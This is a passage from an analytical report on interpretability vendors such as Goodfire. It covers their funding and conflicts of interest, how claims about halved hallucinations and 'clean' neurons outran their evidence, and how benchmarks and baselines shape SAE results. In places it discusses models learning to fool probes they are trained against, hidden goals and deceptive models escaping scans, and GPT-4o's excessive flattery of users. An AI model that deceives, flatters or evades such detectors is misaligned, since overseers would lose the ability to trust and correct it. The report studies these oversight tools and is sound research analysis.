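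AVERI, a nonprofit founded to audit frontier developers, has a stricter policy on money. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when someone asked AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, whether DeepMind had paid for AVERI's audit of it, he said AVERI had taken no compensation for the work.

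Credits are less troubling than cash because an auditor can't pay salaries with them, but they still save it a large bill if it runs a model many thousands of times. A developer could make the next audit harder by stopping the credits. AVERI depends less on any one company because it takes credits from six, but it needs DeepMind's cooperation to test DeepMind's models, whoever pays.

A nonprofit that needs new grants each year has a reason to please its donors, much as a vendor has a reason to please its customers. A foundation that gives money because it fears dangerous AI may be more impressed by an alarming discovery than by a careful report that found nothing. None of the arrangements described here shows that such a preference has distorted a result.

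Brundage mentioned pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the auditor, no developer could punish an auditor for an unwelcome report by withholding the fee. Developers would still control auditors' access unless the arrangement or a law required them to provide it.

### Investors and possible buyers

Investors pay for what they expect a company to become. A vendor raising money benefits from results that suggest one method will work on chatbots, genomes and new materials alike. Evidence of a basic limit to the method hurts it, even if no current customer would notice. Funding announcements are therefore a poor place to look for weaknesses. Goodfire says in its announcement that much work remains, but companies seeking $150 million seldom say much about the chance that the work will fail.

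Anthropic's stake in Goodfire, which dates from the April 2025 round, creates a more specific conflict of interest because Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire reported a damaging finding about an OpenAI model, and could be hurt by one about its own model, Claude. How much this matters depends on the size of the stake and any rights that came with it. OpenAI knew about the investment when it brought Goodfire in, which suggests it considered the risk manageable. There is no public sign that the stake has affected Goodfire's findings about either company.

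The Information reported on 16 November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times Goodfire's valuation in February. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that the two companies discussed a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Also on 16 November, OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its assessors.

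A sale on that scale would dwarf anything a vendor could earn from contracts. Even a 1% chance of selling for $5 billion would be worth

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

to Goodfire's shareholders, as much as the entire fees from fifty $1 million projects. A vendor that hoped to sell itself to a developer would have a strong reason to please that developer's leaders, perhaps by concentrating on research they admire. It would also have a reason to produce valuable results, so the incentive doesn't point only towards flattery.

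Goodfire's reported conduct doesn't fit this well. Mowshowitz writes that, according to the report, Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. It reportedly preferred to sell to several developers. A company owned by OpenAI could hardly have examined models for Anthropic or Google, so staying independent served Goodfire's business as well as its principles. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, had already argued in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview on the podcast of the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, that independent research across several developers speeds up progress.

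This gives independence a price. If several developers will pay to use a vendor that none of them owns, the vendor has a commercial reason to protect its reputation for neutrality. That reason weakens if most of its income comes from one developer, or if the others decide to do the work themselves. The refusal also leaves the vendor free to sell later, at a higher price or to someone else.

### Inspecting a model and changing it

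A vendor that finds a fault in a model usually wants to fix it too. Fixes are easier to sell than diagnoses because the customer can see whether the model's behaviour improves. Selling both creates a conflict of interest, like that of a doctor who sells the drugs they prescribe. Using a detector to change a model can also make the detector less informative.

Goodfire calls its programme for changing models "intentional design". Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, explained it in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the day of the February funding announcement. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror. He wants to use interpretability during training to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which of those things it learns.

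McGrath's example is a text in which the model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses an SAE to break the change that training would make into parts with readable labels. A person could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk, or a language model could make such choices for every example using a list of written principles. McGrath admits that other methods could handle this toy case. He also says that blocking the pirate features fails because the model learns pirate talk another way.

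That last admission is close to the critics' main objection. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which contain a false statement, and a probe flags 90 of those. The developer then trains the model to reduce the number flagged, which drops to 9. This could mean that only 10 false statements remain, if the probe still catches 90% of them. But it could also mean that 90 remain and the training has achieved very little, if the model has learned to make false statements that the probe catches just 10% of the time.

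A developer can check for false statements by comparing the model's answers with the facts. It has no such check for a hidden goal, which is where an internal detector would be most useful. Many safety researchers hope to keep interpretability as an independent test, applied after training, of whether a model behaves well for the right reasons. If the developer has used the same tools to shape the model, a good result is weaker evidence, because training favours whatever lowers the number of flags, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive.

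Goodfire's first reply is that the problem is less general than people assume. In its work on hallucinations, the company ran the probe on a copy of the model that training did not change, and used the probe's outputs as rewards. McGrath reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. He groups this with other techniques under the principle of "not fighting backprop". Backprop is the procedure that calculates how to adjust a model's numbers during training, and the principle is to guide the model towards an easy alternative instead of blocking something that the training data keeps rewarding.

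Using a frozen copy prevents the model from fooling the probe by rearranging the activations that the probe reads. The model could still learn to write false statements that the frozen copy doesn't represent as false. Success with hallucinations also doesn't show whether the method would work on a hidden goal, where nobody can check the answers.

McGrath's other reply is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Tools for training have to use little compute because they run constantly, but a developer can use slower, more thorough ones for a final test. He acknowledges that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent information, so training against some of them might weaken the others as well. He calls all the solutions "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier training run.

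These answers are reasonable, but only experiments can settle the question, and some safety researchers outside Goodfire want them done. Developers already train models on their behaviour every day, which also teaches the models to satisfy an imperfect measure. The commercial difficulty is who decides when there has been enough testing. McGrath's essay names better alignment and learning more from less data as the two main benefits of intentional design. Customers would pay to need less data even if alignment didn't improve, so a vendor could come under pressure to release a technique that saves money before anyone knew how it affected the detectors.

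Goodfire hasn't said that it trains OpenAI's models against internal detectors, and OpenAI's description of the work, which mentions monitoring, debugging and alignment, doesn't establish that it does. A milder form of the problem could arise without such training if OpenAI's researchers keep adjusting a model until Goodfire's tools stop finding faults, because they would gradually be selecting for models that pass those tools' checks.

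A developer could reduce the conflict by having a different vendor run the final test, using methods that the first vendor never trained against. That requires a second vendor with comparable skill, and few exist. Publishing methods openly also makes this harder. Goodfire expects to publish much of its work on new tools, which lets outsiders check them but also lets any developer train against them.

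### The case for selling interpretability

Goodfire's founders considered whether to start a charity or a company. According to Contrary Research, co-founder Ho argued in an online essay in December 2023 that for-profit organisations could grow much faster than nonprofits and would bring new money into AI safety. He expected start-ups that worked on short-term safety problems to end up well placed to work on long-term ones.

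Goodfire has raised money from investors, and some of the work it does with that money has no obvious customer. For example, its researchers have studied the curved shapes in which language models represent concepts such as the periodic table and the tree of life. Investors have probably paid for most of this work so far because they expect future revenue. If that revenue falls short, a vendor is likely to cut research without a customer first.

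Customers also press vendors to make tools that are useful, a pressure that academics may not face. A researcher can spend years explaining small models without anyone asking what the explanations are for. Rakuten needed a filter that worked on Japanese text at a price it could afford, and would have had little use for an elegant account of how the model recognises names. McGrath makes a related complaint, that most interpretability benchmarks measure proxies with no clear link to results that matter. He would rather ask whether the tools help to produce the model that people wanted.

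It is a good test of whether an explanation is useful, but a weaker test of whether it is true. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a model has a hidden goal, because they are paying for the explanation itself.

Ho's second prediction is harder to judge. Many companies need to find personal data in their messages, but only a few train models powerful enough for hidden goals to be a serious danger, so finding personal data is a more reliable source of revenue than work on hidden goals. But a company that once charged fractions of a cent to make a chatbot forget celebrities now has researchers assigned to OpenAI's training runs, and it probably would not have got there so quickly on grants.

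## How claims come to exceed their evidence

Investors and new customers rarely read a vendor's papers, so a vendor has good reason to summarize each result in a sentence. The experiment behind that sentence usually covered one model, one kind of task and a few comparisons. Much of this detail is lost as the result moves from a paper to a company post, a news article and perhaps a policy document. Overclaiming means stating a result more strongly or more generally than its evidence supports. Some startling claims are true, so readers can't detect overclaiming from the wording alone and have to check the original measurement.

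The public record is detailed enough to trace three claims in this way. They come from Goodfire, one of its researchers, and a venture-capital firm that was warning a parliamentary committee against heavy regulation.

### Halving hallucinations

In its February 2026 funding announcement, Goodfire said it had "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". *Features as Rewards*, by seven Goodfire researchers (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment behind this claim. The researchers used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They took their questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

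Suppose the model writes that two countries signed a treaty in 1848, and the date is wrong. One probe marks the words that make a factual claim, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is high enough, the system opens a side conversation in which the model maintains, retracts or corrects what it wrote. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

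The probes learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that searched the web and labelled claims as true or false. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes, and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000.

In the finished system, the correction goes into the answer and the model carries on writing from there. The system drafts 32 candidates for each correction and uses the probes to pick one. With all of this running, hallucinations fell by 58%. If the original model would have made 100 false statements, the reduction breaks down as follows:

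- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer mistakes in the first place.
- 35 disappear because a model that sees corrections in its own answer makes fewer mistakes in the rest of it.
- Corrections and retractions resolve another 13, after subtracting any new errors they introduce.

The system retracted 36% of the false statements it caught and corrected 22%. The other 42% remain. A retraction counts as a success, although the reader learns only that the statement was wrong, not what the right answer is.

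Prasad and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately:

| What the user runs | Fall in hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Untrained model, with the monitor and corrections in the answer | About 31% |
| Trained model, with the monitor and corrections kept outside the answer | 31% |
| Trained model, with the monitor, corrections in the answer and 32 candidates for each | 58% |

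A customer who took only the trained model would see a fall of 10%. Training also made the model better at correcting itself, so its total effect was larger. The full system beat the untrained model with a monitor by about 27 points. Most of that difference probably came from training, since drafting 32 candidates instead of one helped only slightly.

The claim began to lose its conditions within the paper itself. In the abstract, Prasad and colleagues qualify the 58% figure with "when run in tandem with our probing harness", but in their list of contributions they describe the trained model as "58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model", with no mention of the harness. In its funding announcement, Goodfire left out the model, the type of question, the monitor and the 32 candidates, and credited the whole reduction to training. It also rounded 58% down to "half", so it did not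 exaggerate the number itself. SiliconANGLE's article left out the training and attached the figure to the monitoring of finished models. A company that bought only the monitor because of that article could expect a reduction closer to 31%, and only if its questions resembled those in the experiment.

The 58% figure also has weaknesses. Gemini supplied the labels that trained the probes and then graded the final results, so if Gemini consistently misjudges some kind of claim, the probes may have learned the same mistake and the test would not reveal it. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and checked labels by hand. The model also made about 7% fewer factual claims when its answers included corrections (59.1 per answer instead of 63.6), so a small part of the improvement may come from saying less. In rare cases, repeated corrections caused the model to produce degenerate text.

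Goodfire's sentence is defensible if "training" refers to the whole system, but few readers would take it that way. A company raising money benefits from the simpler version. But the same simplification appears in the paper, and researchers of every kind make it, so the wording may reflect habit as much as fundraising. Goodfire also published the figures needed to correct the announcement.

### Neurons that are "already clean"

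A neuron is a single unit in a network, and its activation is one number. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one thing, but many seem to stand for several. The best-known example is a neuron in an early image model called InceptionV1, which responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. If that is right, researchers are very unlikely to understand a network by looking at its neurons directly, and they need a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate the concepts.

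In October 2026, the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that this was largely a misreading. He had helped to create the original evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he describes retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the retrained version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

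He attributes most of the remaining puzzles to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing starts detecting related things as it learns. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the things it detects unrelated.

In preliminary figures from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

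These percentages depend heavily on which activations the researcher counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It seems to have a single function if only its strongest activations are counted, but a mixture of functions if the weak ones are included. Cammarata explains this in a note and says he doesn't think a single score matters much. He included one because early reviewers of a draft without it "felt unanchored without even a rough number". Readers are most likely to repeat these figures, even though he trusted them least as a summary.

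Cammarata calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis", but its title states the conclusion as a fact. Below the title he writes, "We can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters". The detailed evidence for the largest models was to come in a companion paper.

Some coverage went further, such as a Chinese news article by 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, whose headline translates roughly as "Overturning everything! Nick Cammarata's long essay declares that AI is not a black box, and 99% of neurons are clearly visible". The 99% comes from one layer of a retrained image model, but in the headline it reads as a fact about AI in general. Some English-language coverage was more careful than the essay. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article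 in MIT Technology Review, includes a "may" that Cammarata's title lacks.

Goodfire has also published a broader study of neurons. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, summarizes the study's three main findings. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most neurons fired in only one context and for one reason. Automatically written explanations helped predict when neurons would fire.

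The post praises the study but raises the question of which texts Goodfire used. People want interpretability mainly so they can anticipate surprising behaviour, and an explanation that works on ordinary documents may fail on a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), on gibberish, or on a pattern the model has to learn on the spot. Average loss can hide such failures. If all of the 2.9% increase came from one text in a hundred, the loss on that text would almost quadruple. The post suggests testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

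Research from outside Goodfire supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so researchers can trace a behaviour through a similarly small number of neurons. Two of the four authors founded the nonprofit Transluce. The result is a reason to study neurons directly, but a short list of neurons can still be hard to understand.

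Other researchers were less impressed. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

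Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% look impossible to reconcile, but they probably measure different things. Knowing what individual neurons respond to is a long way from knowing how they work together. Suppose a behaviour depends on 20 neurons and researchers understand 90% of all neurons. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that they understand all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Even then, they would have to work out how the 20 interact. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far. Hilton's figure needs the same caution as Cammarata's, because there is no agreed way to count the inner workings of a model.

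In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, Potts (2025) calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas and lists improvements to models that came from it. But he has no success story on safety to point to. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the cause by looking inside the model.

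The Information reported that OpenAI was interested in Cammarata's work while it was in talks to buy Goodfire, but this overlap doesn't show that he wrote the essay for a commercial reason. Good news about interpretability usually helps a company that sells it, but the essay's finding is awkward for Goodfire, which has built products on SAEs. If neurons are legible without an SAE, customers and competitors have less need for that expensive second network. The essay also overturned work that had helped make Cammarata's reputation.

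### The black box before Parliament

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted *written evidence on Large Language Models* to a 2023 inquiry by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The firm urged Britain to support open-source AI and warned that overbearing regulation could hand leadership to China. It also addressed the worry that nobody can see how AI models reach their conclusions, telling the committee that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

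That sentence contains no model, task, comparison or hint of uncertainty. It is also hard to think of a result from 2023 that could have supported it. Anthropic's best-known interpretability paper of that year used SAEs to find understandable features in a small, single-layer language model. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and his own OpenAI project reported its 1.7% the same year. He and Anthropic now think the prospects are much better than those numbers implied, but in 2023 researchers had barely begun work on models of commercial size.

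Andreessen Horowitz repeated the claim in an open letter to President Biden in November 2023. *Lies and deception*, an article about the firm's campaign against an AI bill in California, reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability lead called the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted it. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed the letter, also admitted the claim was false and said he hadn't proofread the letter. According to the same article, Casado still had the letter pinned online several months after his retraction.

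Of the three cases, this one has the clearest link between the claim and the claimant's interests. In a letter opposing the California bill, Andreessen Horowitz said it held investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open-source models. Those companies would face less regulation if legislators believed the black-box problem no longer existed. But that interest doesn't show what the firm knew. Whoever drafted the sentence may have misunderstood the research, and Carmack's account suggests that at least one signatory was careless.

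Researchers disagree about whether the scientists share the blame. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, suggested that the way Anthropic presented its results had contributed to Andreessen Horowitz's mistake. He thought broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" oversold a collection of selected examples. Commenters replied that Anthropic had been clear about how much remained to do, and that the mistake was Andreessen Horowitz's own. One quoted Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, telling the New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Casper called the replies basically fair but maintained that sweeping headlines help such misconceptions spread.

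The commenters have the stronger argument. The paper Casper was reviewing came out in May 2024, after both of Andreessen Horowitz's submissions, and even a careless reading of Anthropic's earlier work on a one-layer model would fall well short of "resolved". The firm seems to have jumped from early progress to a finished solution, whereas the claim in the hallucination case lost its conditions one at a time.

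### What AI developers promise

Developers that study their own models also gain from optimism about interpretability, which makes a powerful model sound safer to release and may eventually help to sell it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote with unusual openness that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations of decisions. He also said that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, and he thanked Goodfire's Tom McGrath for comments on a draft.

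Amodei's most ambitious statements are forecasts. He felt that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way" and would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant a scan highly likely to find many kinds of fault, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's nearer goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

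The same essay also supports a more cautious view. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the company had found at most 3% of them. He also described an experiment in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to diagnose it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but this still falls short of reliably detecting most problems.

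Anthropic's 2027 goal is a forecast, so unlike Goodfire's and Andreessen Horowitz's claims, it can't misstate an existing result. It can still mislead readers who remember the date and forget the conditions. Readers will be able to check the goal soon, but Anthropic would first have to specify which problems count and how often a tool must detect one to be reliable.

Amodei thought interpretability was too immature for governments to require scans of AI models that use it. Andreessen Horowitz had told Parliament that the interpretability problem was already solved. These opposite accounts of the science were both arguments for lighter rules on AI companies, although Amodei supported making developers disclose how they test their models, including with interpretability.

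Nanda, who also works for a developer, expects much less. He argued in 2025 that interpretability will not give highly reliable assurance about powerful models, and that developers should treat it as one safeguard among several. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems on which it could measure progress. The team had previously published negative results on SAEs.

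Amodei and Nanda may disagree less about the tools than about what people can safely conclude from them. A scan that finds 95% of faults would easily meet Anthropic's goal of detecting most problems. But a developer could not treat a clean scan as proof that a model has no hidden goal, because such a goal might be among the 5% of faults the scan misses, and a deceptive model might be especially hard to scan. Nanda has interests too, since his argument supports his team's strategy, but his example shows that working for an AI developer doesn't force a researcher to promote the field.

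### Do vendors overclaim more than others?

These cases can't settle the question. They became known because someone found them striking or objectionable, and Goodfire appears in two of them partly because it publishes more than its rivals. The strongest claim had the least evidence and came from a firm that had run none of the experiments.

Academics and nonprofits also have reasons to exaggerate. A striking result can win a researcher a job or a grant, and nonprofits have donors to please. Universities and nonprofits escape some of the pressures on vendors, such as the need to use papers to sell a product. But a customer who relies on a vendor's inflated claim may demand a refund, a risk that academics mostly don't face.

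To make such judgements less subjective, Casper wrote down ten things that Anthropic's May 2024 paper might achieve, and the probability of each, before it was published. For each item with probability p, the paper gained 1 − p points if it achieved the item and lost p points if it did not. If his probabilities were accurate, the expected score was zero. The paper scored −0.74, mainly because Anthropic had not shown that its methods could compete with others on practical tasks. Fixing the predictions in advance stops a critic from changing the standard after seeing the results. But the score measures a paper against one person's expectations, and a paper can fall short of those without overclaiming.

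A fairer comparison would take a random sample of papers from vendors, AI developers, universities and nonprofits. Readers who did not know where each paper came from would compare its main claim with its results and record any condition that had gone missing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

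papers in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that overclaim. If vendors overclaimed in 40% of papers and academics in 30%, this comes to about 350 papers per group, probably more than all the interpretability vendors have published. If the vendors' share were 60%, about 40 papers would be enough. Researchers could therefore find out whether vendors are much worse than academics, but probably not whether they are slightly worse.

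They would also need to compare the same kinds of document. Goodfire's funding announcement omitted most of the conditions that its paper had attached to the claim about hallucinations, so a study of papers alone would miss the largest change. A vendor's announcement should be compared with a university's press release, because its writers also have to summarize an experiment in a sentence.

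## How the choice of test and baseline shapes the result

Even a carefully worded result depends on the test, which the vendor usually designs. The vendor chooses the task, the data, the metric and the baseline (the simpler or cheaper method it compares the tool with). It also chooses the threshold at which a detector raises an alarm and how many versions to try before reporting one. Any of these choices can raise or lower the same tool's ranking.

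Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide the best evidence that the choice of test and baseline shapes the result. Vendors built early products on SAEs, and outside researchers have since compared SAEs with cheaper methods.

### One filter, seven comparisons

Goodfire's personal-data filter for Rakuten reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that runs alongside the main one. Its SAE has 32,768 features, which a classifier uses to label each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Goodfire compared this SAE probe with several alternatives:

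| Alternative | How the SAE probe compared |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with written instructions to find personal data | Far better (96% against 51%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with written instructions | Similar, at about 1/500 of the cost |
| GPT-5 Mini, with written instructions | Similar, at about 1/10 of the cost |
| Probes on raw activations, real messages | Better |
| Probes on raw activations, synthetic English messages | Not better |
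| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, exact matches | About equal |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, partial matches | Worse |

The percentages are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of flagged items that really are personal data) with recall R (the share of personal data that gets flagged):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

DeBERTa is a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers trained it further on the same task.

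All seven results can be true, but a salesperson could present a breakthrough by quoting only the first row, and a buyer who saw only the last might choose DeBERTa. Goodfire's customer page gives the savings over language-model judges as 15 to 500 times, while the research post gives 10 to 500. The SAE isn't responsible for these savings, because a probe on Llama's raw activations costs about as little to run, and DeBERTa would probably cost even less.

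The last two rows differ only in the metric. An exact match requires the filter to mark precisely the right tokens, while a partial match requires it to mark at least half of them, under any category of personal data. If a customer's address takes up ten tokens, a filter that masks all ten and the comma after them fails the exact test, although nothing private gets through. Masking only five of the ten is enough to pass the partial test, even if the house number is left visible. Rakuten presumably cares most about how much private text gets through, which neither metric measures directly.

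Goodfire published the unfavourable comparisons itself. It also asked why anyone would use its probes instead of a fine-tuned model, and answered, "For some contexts, you shouldn't!" In favour of probes, it argues that a customer can add more of them to the same small model at almost no extra running cost, without affecting the existing ones. That matters much more to a company with dozens of rules to enforce than to one that only wants to filter out personal data.

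### SAEs against prompts and word counts

A public benchmark lets outsiders make some of these choices. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. It tested whether various methods could detect each concept in a text and whether they could steer the model to write about it.

For the detection test, an OpenAI model wrote texts that contained the concept, and harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For the steering test, the model being steered answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards the concept. A language model judge then gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction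 and writing fluently.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means is one of the simplest white-box methods. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks. Prompting, which here means asking a language model in words, needs no access to activations and was by far the best way to steer.

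Vendors could truthfully advertise that probes beat SAEs at detection or that SAEs beat probes at steering, depending on which they sell, and would have no reason to mention prompting in either case.

The two SAE rows use the same SAEs and differ only in how the researchers chose a feature for each concept. Relying on the existing label gave a detection score of 0.695. Picking the feature that best separated 144 labelled examples, which cost less than a cent to generate, raised it to 0.917. Counting words scored almost as high, at 0.914, without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that texts written by a language model contain telltale words, so even a poor tool can score highly on them.

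The way Wu and colleagues combined the judge's three scores also affects which method ranks higher. Suppose one method produces fluent, relevant answers that ignore the concept (scores of 2, 2 and 0), while another is mediocre at everything (1, 1 and 1). An ordinary average ranks the first method higher, by 1.33 to 1, even though it did no steering. They used the harmonic mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so the second method ranks higher, by 1 to 0.

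Each steering method was tried at 14 strengths, with the best strength chosen on half of the instructions and scored on the other half. Without that split, luck could have decided some of the rankings. If all 14 strengths were equally good and their measured scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them would look about 0.085 better than it was, which is more than the 0.074 gap between SAEs and difference in means.

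The benchmark's designers also had an interest in the result, because ReFT-r1, which performed best among the methods that steer through activations, is their own. Their choice of concepts both helped and hurt SAEs. Every concept came from an SAE feature, so there was always a feature to find, but software wrote the labels, and many described individual words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that bad labels explain part of the SAEs' poor result.

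Better labels seem to help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features to post tags, such as "baseball", from eleven Stack Exchange forums and kept only the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, had scored in AxBench. Steering still did worse than prompting. When they tested 100 random features with the Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as before.

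The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because it uses two different sets of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which tested it on the old labels. Prompting did clearly better on the Stack Exchange tags than on those labels, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept.

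Choosing the 50 best matches is reasonable in research on whether SAE features can steer at all. A vendor can do the same when it picks concepts for a demonstration, but a customer who needs a particular concept may find that the SAE has no good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call this kind of steering "controlled damage" to the model and think that makes it less useful in production.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

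Google DeepMind's interpretability team had more reason than most to want SAEs to succeed, since it had invested heavily in them and released a large public collection. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described a test on which they had thought SAEs might have an advantage. The task was to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by a jailbreak. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. Some of the new prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

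The team had hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so cope better with new prompts. Instead, it found that:

- A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks.
- A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples.
- A probe on about 20 features fitted them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks.
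- Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's approximation of the activations than on the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from datasets with different formatting, and SAE features revealed giveaways such as brackets at the end of a prompt. The team removed these before the comparison. A linear probe trained on the original data might have learned to detect brackets and then failed on new prompts, in which case SAEs could have done better. The researchers acknowledge that the clean-up slightly favoured the linear probe, though they think they could have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

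Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that even a perfect SAE might have lost this comparison. In his view, it tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts, and a perfect list of a model's concepts would not guarantee that. He would rather test cases in which a person reads the features and removes the irrelevant ones, such as gender in a system that guesses people's occupations from their biographies. His team had done this with SAEs, but he conceded that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than it looked.

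A member of the DeepMind team replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, so the result still counts against SAEs. He added that this test was only one of several reasons he changed his mind. The team had also seen SAEs fail at other practical tasks, and considered their few successes rather contrived. In one of these, the vendor Tilde used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (compact codes for matching text patterns) in its programs. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs could probably capture such a simple concept easily.

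Marks has a point about what SAEs are for, but it doesn't help a vendor sell detectors. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests should train a linear probe, which was cheaper and performed better. DeepMind's team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring a model when nobody yet knows what is wrong with it and so there are no examples to label.

### Why Goodfire's result was different

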